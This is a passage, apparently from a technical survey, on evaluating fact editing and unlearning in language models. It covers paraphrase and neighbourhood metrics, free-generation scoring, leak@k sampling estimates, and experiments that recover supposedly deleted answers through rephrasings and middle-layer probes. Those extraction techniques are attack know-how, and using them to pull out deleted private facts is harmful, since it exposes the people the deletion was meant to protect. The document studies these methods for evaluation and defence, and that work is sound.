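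| pass | pass | pass | The deletion looks clean | ROME: 99.9, 99.1, 78.9 |
| fail | fail | pass | The edit failed | No edit: 16.3, 18.6, 83.0 |

The second row matches only loosely, because plain fine-tuning made the model favor the new answer for nearly every neighbour rather than banning the old one. That would correspond to placing Salamanca and Seville in Sweden.

The edits in the first four rows all score above 97% on efficacy, so efficacy alone cannot separate them. They differ in the text that the edited models write. The same researchers edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After constrained fine-tuning, the model wrote that Curie had helped to develop vaccines when given one prompt, and that he had discovered radium when given another. If the aim was to make the model forget Curie's work in physics, the edit failed on the second prompt.

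Edits tied to one wording are still common in 2026. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) describes a method that adds a gated correction to one layer of the model. Each edit has a vector, called its address, and the correction takes effect only when the layer's current input matches that vector closely enough. Across three models and three datasets, efficacy was between 95.5% and 99.9% and locality between 98.1% and 100%, but the models answered only 21.7% to 47.2% of rephrasings correctly. This gap arises because the gates barely open for most rephrasings. In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits, the average gate value was 0.860 on the original request and 0.057 on rephrasings.

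ALOE injects facts, but this failure could seriously undermine a deletion made with the same design. The layer's original weights stay in place beneath the correction, so when the gate is fully closed the model computes exactly what it did before the edit, including the old answer. AlphaEdit, another method in the same comparison, had the opposite problem on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It got 80% to 90% of rephrasings right, but its locality fell to between 33% and 58%.

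An editing method can miss rephrasings of a fact and also change neighbouring facts, partly because of how models represent sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the internal vectors for a sentence, a rewording with the same meaning, and a distractor with a different meaning but many of the same words. The distractor was often closer to the original than the rewording was, at every depth of the models, although less often in the later layers. They also found that weight edits shift the answers to prompts that share words with the edit prompt. "University of Salamanca, which is located in" shares more words with the Madrid edit prompt than the rephrasing about "the country that is home to" does, so an edit could change the answer about Salamanca and miss the rephrasing. A demanding test would pair rephrasings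 that use very different words from the edit prompt with neighbour prompts that use nearly the same words.

### What a high combined score can hide

The harmonic mean gives equal weight to a fact that survives rephrasing and to damage to a neighbouring fact. That may suit inserting a fact, but the two failures matter very differently when the aim is to delete one. Suppose Method X scores 100% on efficacy, 90% on rephrasings and 100% on neighbours, while Method Y scores 100%, 100% and 79%. X has the higher combined score, 96.4% against 91.9%, but it leaves the old answer in place for a tenth of the rephrasings. Y leaves it in place for none, so a person whose address was in the model would have good reason to choose Y.

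The paraphrase score is an average over rephrasings, so it doesn't show how many facts had at least one failure. In the run of 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, where about 110 edits failed on the edit prompt, the combined score was 85.8%. The paraphrase score was 88.6%, so the old answer was still at least as probable as the new one on 11.4% of the rephrasings. CounterFact has two rephrasings per fact, so these failures affected about 1,140 facts if both rephrasings failed each time, or about 2,280 if only one did. Either number is more than ten times the number of edits that failed on the edit prompt.

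A deletion fails if even one wording returns the old answer, so the worst result for each fact is more informative than the mean. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) take this view in their evaluation of unlearning in *Learning What to Forget*. They follow Singh and colleagues, who showed that models that appear to have forgotten something may still give it when the question is paraphrased or slightly altered, and who recommended scoring the worst case across variants. The worst case depends on how many variants the evaluator tries, and two is very few when an attacker can have a program write hundreds.

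### Rephrasings that keep the subject's name

The rephrasings in CounterFact are also easier than the word "rephrasing" suggests. They come from hand-written sentence templates for each relation, with a slot for the subject. Hase and colleagues note that the subject's wording therefore never changes. Most of the variety comes from an irrelevant sentence placed in front. In a record about the American football player Percy Snow, one of the two rephrasings reads "It is found in the Indomalayan realm. Percy Snow plays in the position of". The test checks that the extra sentence doesn't change the answer.

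The paraphrase prompts closely resemble the prompts used to compute the edits. ROME and MEMIT both put random text in front of the subject's exact name when they compute the key, and in front of the whole prompt when they search for the new value. ROME's paraphrase score of 99.1% therefore shows that the edit still works with unrelated text and a different verb. It provides little evidence about prompts that identify the university in another way, such as "UAM", "Universidad Autónoma de Madrid" or "the university on the Cantoblanco campus". ROME's update fixes the layer's output for one key, and a different name produces a different key, which may or may not be close enough for the edit to work.

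Some later tests go further. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) adds text before the edit prompt that is related to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, whereas CounterFact uses text unrelated to any of them. In the Madrid example, a passage about Spanish cities might make the model answer "Spain" again. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) adds multiple-choice questions that include the old answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Neither change requires prompts that call the subject by a different name, so an evaluator who wants to test a deletion would have to write those separately.

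### Neighbourhood prompts and the two answers

The standard neighbourhood scores have a different weakness, because they measure only the two answers involved in the edit. Suppose an edit suppresses the word "Spain" everywhere. After the Salamanca prompt, the probability of Spain falls from 0.85 to 0.02 and every other answer grows in proportion, so Sweden rises from 0.001 to about 0.0065. The model passes the pairwise test because Spain is still more probable than Sweden, and its normalised score is 0.99 because Sweden's probability has hardly changed. But Spain has lost 98% of its probability, so the model will almost always give a wrong answer about a university that the edit was not meant to affect.

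*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar gap in tests of fact injection. It begins with an edit that made a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with Rome, and words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", became more likely. CounterFact could not detect either effect, because its neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject and its scores don't include "Vatican".

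They responded with a harder version of the dataset, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For an edit that changes an actress's native language from French to English, a test prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right completion is still French. They also replaced the comparison of two answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens w before and after the edit:

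$$\text{neighbourhood KL} = \sum_{w} p(w \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid q)}{p'(w \mid q)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and increases as the distributions become more different. In the Salamanca example it would be about 2.9 with natural logarithms, so it would detect the ban on "Spain" that both standard scores miss.

The table shows results for single edits to GPT-J. Each score is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the injected one.

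| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The unedited model also loses 0.20, perhaps because models tend to repeat a word that has just appeared in the prompt, so editing does not account for the whole drop. But ROME and MEMIT lose more than twice as much, and constrained fine-tuning moves from joint last among the editors to first. Adding the edited statement also multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning.

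CounterFact+ does not apply directly to every deletion, because an edit that only lowers the probability of "Spain" has no new statement to put before the test prompt. An evaluator could mention the Autonomous University first and then ask about Salamanca. After an Empty Response edit, this would show whether the word "dummy" carries over to other universities.

### The 2026 study of locality

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues asked whether the usual locality scores measure damage at all. They gave an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,000 of the questions that zsRE uses to check for side effects. Another language model judged that only about 33% of the responses agreed with the dataset's answers. For CounterFact, the figure was 51%. The remaining questions test whether an edit preserved knowledge that the model did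 not show before the edit.

Scoring also caused problems. Even when the model knew the zsRE answer, its response matched the dataset's exact string only 0.5% of the time, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name. Teacher forcing gives too much credit because it supplies the start of each answer. The model got 40.6% of answer tokens right on questions it knew and 37.6% on questions it didn't. The pairwise test on CounterFact has a similar bias. The unedited model preferred the dataset's true answer 81.2% of the time even when its own response had disagreed with that answer.

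Liu and colleagues propose to ignore the dataset's answers and compare the model with its former self. For each neighbourhood prompt they take the k most probable next tokens before the edit, S, and after it, S′, and compute the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{k}$$

To compare this with the older scores, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once with MEMIT and varied λ, which controls how strongly MEMIT protects other knowledge, from 150 to 1.5 million. The pairwise neighbourhood score varied by only 2.6 points across all these settings and the unedited model. Top-1 overlap fell from 100% with no edit to 74.1% under the weakest protection, and top-10 overlap fell to 70.8%. On zsRE, the teacher-forcing score rose after editing, from 38.5% to 43.4% at the standard setting, while top-1 overlap fell to 43.6%.

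They then ranked ten editing methods on both datasets. If a score captures a real property of the methods, the two rankings should roughly agree. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.10 for the older locality scores and 0.82 for the new measures. On zsRE, the teacher-forcing score put AlphaEdit slightly ahead of MEMIT (45.3% against 43.3%), although AlphaEdit preserved the most probable next token on fewer prompts (32.6% against 46.0%).

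The case against the old scores is convincing, but the new ones have limits. They agree with λ partly because λ restrains changes to the model's internal values and the overlap scores measure change. They count every change as damage, even a harmless switch from one good wording to another. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores cover only the first token after the prompt. For deletion, the result depends heavily on the choice of k. If an edit suppressed only "Spain" and left the other candidates in order, top-1 overlap on the Salamanca prompt would drop to zero, but top-10 overlap would still be at least 90%.

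### Retention and the deleted fact

A neighbourhood score helps distinguish a successful deletion from a damaged model. A model that can no longer write normal text will not name Spain after any prompt, so it will pass on the edit prompt and on every rephrasing. If the model still names Spain for Salamanca and Seville, such damage is a much less likely explanation for those passes.

A high neighbourhood score gives no evidence that the target fact has gone, because the simplest way to preserve the neighbours is to change nothing. An unedited model has a top-k overlap of 100% by definition. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, had the highest overlap on CounterFact. It preserved the top token on 97.7% of neighbourhood prompts, but its efficacy was only 18.0%. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested four methods on GPT-J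 with 10,000 edits. MEND had the best neighbourhood score, at 83.0%, almost equal to the unedited model's 83.5%, but its efficacy was 15.7% because it had left the model nearly unchanged.

Retention can even work against a deletion, since a model that still places Madrid in Spain can infer the deleted answer.

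## Tests that let the model answer freely or many times

Paraphrase and neighbourhood tests change the question. An evaluator can also keep the same question and either let the model write until it stops or ask it many times and check every reply. Methods that score close to 100% on efficacy do much worse on both of these tests, but the two tests give different evidence about whether the old answer is gone.

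### Two ways to score the same edit

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether edits with near-perfect scores would correct a model's answers in ordinary use. They tested six methods on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT, MEND and a form of fine-tuning called FT-M change the model's existing weights. GRACE and WISE store their edits in added memory. The researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of the original model, so later edits could not damage earlier ones.

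The researchers used 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact, and built a third dataset, QAEdit, with 19,249 records from three public collections of factual questions. In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer is Horacio Coppola. For each model, they kept only the QAEdit questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. A correct answer after the edit is therefore unlikely to be something the model already knew.

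They scored every edit under two protocols, which differ in four parts:

| | Usual editing protocol | Free-generation protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the question alone, as in the edit | the question after the words "Please answer the question" |
| Generation | teacher forcing | the model continues from its own words |
| End of the answer | cut to the length of the correct answer | a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
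| Scoring | share of tokens that match | another language model, GPT-4o-mini, marks the answer right or wrong |

Average efficacy, reported as reliability, fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. The new dataset, QAEdit, cannot be the main cause of the drop, because scores also fell sharply on the two older ones.

### Teacher forcing, partial matching and truncation

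To see how teacher forcing raises a score, suppose that "Horacio Coppola" splits into four tokens: "Hor", "acio", "Cop" and "pola". As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, the evaluator joins the question to the whole correct answer, runs the model once, and reads off its prediction at each position. An edit that only partly worked might give this result:

1. After the question, the model's top prediction is "Juan", which is wrong.
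2. The evaluator has supplied "Hor" regardless, and the model predicts "acio", which is right.
3. After "Horacio", it predicts "Cop", which is right.
4. After "Horacio Cop", it predicts "pola", which is right.

Three of the four tokens match, so the score is 0.75. Teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the next prediction, so one error cannot lead to others. If the same model writes freely, it starts with "Juan", adds a surname that goes with Juan, and never produces "Coppola".

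The score of 0.75 also depends on partial matching, which averages over tokens instead of checking whether the whole answer is right. The answer names the wrong husband, so a judge that marks it as a whole would score it 0.

If the evaluator cuts an output to the length of the correct answer, whatever follows the answer is hidden. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. For a question with the correct answer "April 1st", the output was "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both outputs look perfect after truncation.

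Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each part on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table below arranges their results, in percentages, starting with the usual protocol and changing one more part in each row.

| | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
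| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge in place of partial matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No truncation | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points when the prompt is the bare question, compared with 7.9 points when the instruction is present. Removing truncation has a much larger effect with the bare question than with the instruction. FT-M falls from 100.0% to 20.2% with the bare question, because the edited model gives the right answer and then keeps generating text. The instruction seems to help the model stop after the answer.

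Part of this drop comes from the judge's instructions, which require it to mark a correct answer as incorrect if the model repeats it. So some failures are cases where the model produced the new fact but kept repeating it. That matters to a user, but it is a different fault from not having learned the new fact.

The results are worse still when edits accumulate. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, made one at a time to the same model, the average across all methods and models was 9.3%. FT-M did best, with 40.5%.

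### Free generation in later research

Several editing papers from 2026 have adopted free generation. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows the protocol of Yang and colleagues, with answers of up to 40 tokens and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but keeps teacher forcing for one table. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) drops teacher forcing and allows 50 tokens for ordinary chat models and 1,024 for models that write out their reasoning first.

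*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports both kinds of score after long runs of edits. On MQuAKE, a dataset that tests whether models can reason with edited facts, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with free generation on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On a Qwen model of similar size, it scored 98.6% with teacher forcing and 20.1% with free generation.

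Teacher forcing may not account for all of that gap, because the researchers also changed the prompt format. They edited with an unfinished sentence, such as "jazz was created in the country of", but generated answers through a question-and-answer prompt in the model's chat format. On Qwen, AlphaEdit did better on reworded questions (38.9%) than on the edit prompts (20.1%). That would be strange if the edit had simply failed, but an unfinished sentence may fit badly into a chat format.

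The scoring rule still matters without teacher forcing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways. The figures are percentages.

| | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Free generation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
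| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The unedited model already gets nearly half marks with teacher forcing, so less of a high score on that measure comes from the edit than it appears. The judge gives AlphaEdit a higher score than exact matching does, and RLEdit a lower one. Gu and colleagues distrust the judge because the correct answers usually have fewer than five tokens, while the evaluation may let the model write as many as 512, in which case most of the text the judge reads is surplus.

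### What a missing new answer says about the old one

All these studies test injection. When the judge marks an answer about Grete Stern's husband as wrong, it does not record whether the model repeated its old mistake, named a third person or wrote nonsense. The 43.8% on zsRE therefore doesn't mean that the old answer survived in the other 56.2% of cases. Testing whether an old answer has gone requires searching the output for it.

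The original fact probably did survive in some cases. GRACE, like ALOE, leaves the original weights in place and applies an edit only when the input closely resembles a stored one. Its score dropped sharply when an instruction came before the question, which suggests that the edit often failed to activate, and the model would then give the old answer. The FT-M model's repetition of the new answer provides no similar evidence that the original fact survived.

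*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which an edited model first gave the new fact, then retracted it and answered from its original knowledge. An evaluator who cut off the output after the first few words would have counted this edit as a success.

Gu and colleagues gave the edited model a multiple-choice question that included both the old and the new answer, and told it to choose from its own memory. In one case the model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked which fictional universe a character belongs to, but chose its old answer, "New Gods", from the options. Across the 1,000 facts, the unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. After editing, the figure was 79.4% with AlphaEdit, 41.9% with RLEdit and 37.3% with UltraEdit. UltraEdit made the model write the new answer in well over half of cases, but hardly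 raised how often the model chose it from the options. This is a demanding test of deletion, because including the old answer in the question may lead a model to choose it even if the model would never have produced it unprompted.

If an evaluator used the usual protocol to look for an old answer, teacher forcing and partial matching would overstate how much of a long answer remains, and truncation would understate it. For example, a model that wrote "dummy, a university in Spain" would pass a deletion test if the evaluator read only the first word. The judge would also need new instructions. The ones Yang and colleagues used would mark "Spain, Spain, Spain" as incorrect, but a deletion test must count it as a leak.

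### The chance of at least one leak

Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, but most deployed models sample, so an evaluator also needs to know how often the old answer appears.

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer contains the old one. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

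$$P(\text{at least one leak in } k \text{ draws}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Solving for k gives the number of draws needed to reach a chosen probability P of at least one leak:

$$k \geq \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Example edits A, B and C left Spain with probabilities of 0.25, 0.04 and 0.001 on the edit prompt. Ten draws from Edit A give a 94% chance of seeing Spain at least once. Twenty draws from Edit B give a 56% chance, and a thousand from Edit C give 63%.

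| | Probability of Spain per draw | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.25 | 3 | 11 |
| Edit B | 0.04 | 17 | 74 |
| Edit C | 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

Edit C has an erasure score of 0.999, but one person with a script could still get it to answer "Spain" in an afternoon. If a thousand users each ask once instead, the chance that at least one of them sees "Spain" is the same 63%. That answer would also stand out, because 99% of the replies are "dummy" and about one in ten of the rest is "Spain".

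In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this formula to measure how easily a model reproduces passages from its training text. They first checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, an open model. The share of runs in which a passage appeared at least once in 1,000 samples matched the calculation.

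The calculation also takes little compute. The evaluator can run the model once over the correct text and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which gives p without any sampling. The tokens are forced, as in teacher forcing, but multiplying their probabilities keeps the penalty for an unlikely first token, whereas an average of token matches hides it. The product covers only one exact wording, so the true leak rate is higher if the model can also write "It is in Spain" or "a Spanish city". *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to a newer type of language model, taking each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

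Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model is quite likely to produce. On one 50-token passage that Hayes and colleagues studied, greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the passage and never returned to it. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

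Across 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B, while sampling with enough queries extracted 9.04% and 16.07%. With only a few draws, sampling can extract less than greedy decoding. For Pythia 2.8B, it took about 17 draws for the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing to come close to the greedy rate. The same is true of Edit B, where greedy decoding answers "Spain" every time but a single random draw does so only once in 25.

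### How sampling settings change the result

These probabilities apply to sampling from the model's full distribution at a temperature of 1. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, including just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a set limit.

A limit of 0.2 would change all three examples. Under Edit A, Sweden alone has 0.30, so it is the only candidate left and Spain can never appear. "Dummy" has the same effect under Edit C. Under Edit B, Spain is the most probable token but has only 0.04, so at least four other tokens are needed to reach 0.2. Spain's probability then rises to between one in six and one in five, several times its original value. A claim that a fact doesn't leak under sampling therefore means little without the settings, especially if users can change them.

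### leak@k and its estimator

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, built a deletion test on repeated sampling. They tested unlearning methods, which train a model to lose a whole set of documents or questions, and not the editing methods that target one triple. Their measure works for either. Each sampled answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the deleted information it contains, and leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among k answers:

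$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right]$$

If the score can only be 0 or 1, this is the formula from before, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. Suppose an evaluator draws n = 200 answers to a question and c = 2 of them leak. The obvious estimate of p is 0.01, which gives a 47% chance of at least one leak in 64 draws. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this method consistently underestimates how often a model writes at least one working program in k attempts, which is the same statistical problem. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then levels off, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

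The better estimator counts sets of answers. Out of all the ways to choose k answers from the n, it finds the share that include at least one leak:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 200 answers leak the fact and k = 64, a random set of 64 answers leaves out the first leak with probability 136/200 and then the second with probability 135/199. The product is 0.46, so the estimated chance of at least one leak in 64 answers is 54%. This estimator is unbiased because any k of the 200 answers are k independent draws, so each set contains no leak with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the sets keeps that expected value and reduces the noise. For answers scored between 0 and 1, the estimator averages the highest score in each set.

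An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single fact. For Edit C, the true value for k = 128 is 12%. With 200 answers, there is an 82% chance that none contains Spain, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one does, the estimate is 64%. A reliable estimate for one fact therefore requires far more than 200 samples, or the calculation from token probabilities. Averages over a benchmark vary much less. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated an evaluation on 400 questions 25 times, the results for k = 128 had a standard deviation of less than 0.01.

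### Results on three benchmarks

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question on three benchmarks. On TOFU, the task was to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 invented authors, covered by 400 questions. They counted an answer as a leak if another model judged that it implied the correct one. On MUSE-News, the task was to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama model forget BBC news articles. Because the correct answers there are short keywords, they scored each output by the share of the correct answer's words it contained.

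The table gives leak@k in percent, at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. "Retrained" is a model trained without the material to forget, and RULE is the researchers' own method. GradDiff lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while training normally on the rest of the data. NPO does the same but limits how strongly it lowers that probability, and SimNPO, BLUR-NPO and NPO+ENT are variants of NPO. LoUK and PMC are other methods.

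| | TOFU: k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | MUSE: k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 | 38 | 87 | 97 |
| Retrained | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 | – | – | – |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 22 | 63 | 93 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 | 23 | 77 | 94 |
| SimNPO | – | – | – | 29 | 81 | 95 |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6 | 58.9 | 76.4 | – | – | – |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 | 12 | 54 | 79 |
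| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| PMC | 1.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 | – | – | – |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 15 | 50 | 68 |

On MUSE, GradDiff and NPO appear partly successful when the model is sampled once, but are almost indistinguishable from the original model when it is sampled 128 times. The number of samples can also change how methods rank. On TOFU, LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer, but more often over 128 answers.

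After NPO, some TOFU answers must leak often and others hardly ever. If every answer leaked 20.6% of the time, 16 draws would expose about 98% of them, but the measured figure is 55.8%.

Greedy decoding doesn't reliably identify the facts that leak. In one comparison on TOFU, it leaked the answers to 19% of the questions. Sampling lowered the leak rate on those questions from 100% to 62.4% and raised it on the rest from 0% to 10.7%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate rose only from 19% to 20.5%, and comparing the averages alone would not reveal them.

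A leak often depends on a single early token. The answer to one MUSE question, about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, is £45.50. In the sampled answers that leaked, the model gave "4" a probability of only about 0.18 after the pound sign, but gave the correct final digit a probability of 0.86. The unlearning had made the start of the answer less likely but had little effect on most of the rest.

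Sampling settings affected leakage as the three examples suggest. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k under a top-p limit of 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it grew clearly with no limit, even at a temperature of 0.2. When the NPO model was asked for an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, the answer that leaked the most in 128 draws was a wrong name under the top-p limit of 0.2 and the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, with no limit. On MUSE, higher temperatures also increased leakage.

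The third benchmark, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, here in biology. RMU leaked more as k rose, both on the multiple-choice questions and when a judge read its free answers. The free answers are better evidence because the rise in the multiple-choice score may come only from guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten draws.

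NPO showed no leakage on WMDP however many times the researchers sampled, but only because it had damaged the model. The model's accuracy stayed at 26%, about the same as random guessing, and its free answers were gibberish. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94.2% of the time.

### Training on the sampled leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that existing methods leak because they train against a fixed list of answers, which leaves other wordings of the same information untouched. RULE, their remedy, goes looking for those wordings:

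1. Unlearn the original list with an existing method.
2. Sample many answers to each question from the resulting model (20 per question on TOFU, 50 on MUSE).
3. Add every answer that leaks to the list.
4. Unlearn the longer list, and repeat from step 2.

Three rounds took about two hours on either benchmark. The method also samples answers to questions the model should still be able to answer, and uses the good ones to protect that knowledge.

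On TOFU, RULE's leak rate at 128 draws was 4.1%, compared with 83.5% for GradDiff, the method it started from. The model scored 39.7% on the other authors, slightly above the original model's 36.9%. On MUSE, RULE still leaked 68% at 128 draws. That was better than BLUR-NPO's 79%, but RULE was slightly worse on a single draw and cut the score on retained knowledge from 32% to 20%.

The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because of how the training questions relate to the test. On TOFU, RULE trains on the same 400 questions used in the evaluation and picks out leaks with the evaluation's own score. On MUSE, the researchers wrote new training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. The TOFU result may therefore be better evidence about those particular questions than about the facts behind them.

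### Leaks from a model that never saw the text

A correct answer among many samples need not come from memory. The first table in *Leak@k* includes a question about the new number for Polish bus route 666, which runs to the town of Hel. The correct answer is 669. Several unlearned models produce it within 64 samples, and so does the model retrained without the article about the change.

The question makes the answer easy to guess. A model that picked at random from the ten numbers from 660 to 669 would have a 99.9% chance of picking 669 at least once in 64 draws. In another example, the retrained model correctly says that hackers stole 100 gigabytes of data from a Russian weapons maker, a round figure that anyone might guess.

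A model is much less likely to produce a long passage by luck than a short one. Hayes and colleagues checked their method on 50-token passages from emails the model had never seen, and measured how many had at least a 10% chance of appearing word for word. The rate stayed at effectively zero until they allowed more than 50,000 queries. The facts in editing datasets are often only one or two tokens long, so repeated sampling will produce many of them from any model that can make a sensible guess. On TOFU, the retrained model had never trained on the 20 authors, yet it leaked 62.2% at 128 draws, more than BLUR-NPO did.

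## Experiments that try to recover the deleted answer

In a recovery experiment, the evaluator searches for the old answer in different ways, rather than sampling many answers to one question. The evaluator may reword the question, ask it in another language, put other text before the prompt, or read the model's middle layers. These experiments find many old answers even after edits with near-perfect efficacy. However, some of those answers could come from a lucky guess, the prompt itself, or other facts the model still has.

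### Efficacy and recovery on the same edits

In 2023, Patil and colleagues measured efficacy and recovery on the same deletions. They count a fact as recovered if its old answer is among B candidates. They allow several candidates because an attacker may be able to try each one or act on all of them at once, and because the person concerned, or a regulator, would not accept a short list that contains the answer. The right value of B depends on the situation. A login page may allow only three attempts, while sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

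For N deleted facts, let yᵢ be the old answer to fact i and Cᵢ the candidates gathered for it. Then

$$\text{recovery rate at } B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y_i \in C_i\,\right] \qquad \text{with } |C_i| = B$$

The main experiment used the 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. The researchers deleted each fact separately with ROME and then gathered 20 candidates in three ways:

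- The top-word test applies the logit lens to several middle layers and collects the most probable words in each.
- The layer-change test collects the words whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer often becomes probable in the middle layers and fades before the last.
- The rephrasing test samples answers to rewordings of the prompt that another model wrote.

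The top-word and layer-change tests require access to the model's internals, but anyone who can query the model can run the rephrasing test.

Besides Fact Erasure, Empty Response and Error Injection, the researchers tried three objectives of their own. Head Projection pushes the old answer out of the top candidates in the middle layers as well as in the output. Max-Entropy spreads the probabilities in those layers as evenly as possible. The rephrasing defence applies Fact Erasure to the edit prompt and five rewordings of it. The table shows the results in percent.

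| Objective (with ROME) | Rewrite score | Top-word recovery | Layer-change recovery | Rephrasing recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 99.6 | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Fact Erasure | 99.7 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| Error Injection | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| Head Projection | 99.7 | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Max-Entropy | 99.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Rephrasing defence | 98.9 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |

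The rewrite scores are all within one percentage point of each other, but top-word recovery ranges from 1.7% to 99.2%. Incomplete edits cannot explain this range. Under Fact Erasure, the total shortfall in efficacy is what it would be if about two facts had kept all their original probability, yet the top-word test recovered 130 facts.

The same gap is clearer with MEMIT on zsRE, where Fact Erasure and Empty Response had the same rewrite score, but top-word recovery was 42.5% after Fact Erasure and 88.6% after Empty Response. The wording of the empty response also affects recovery. With ROME on CounterFact, replacing "dummy" with "I don't know" lowered the rewrite score by less than a point but raised top-word recovery from 36.8% to 54.9%.

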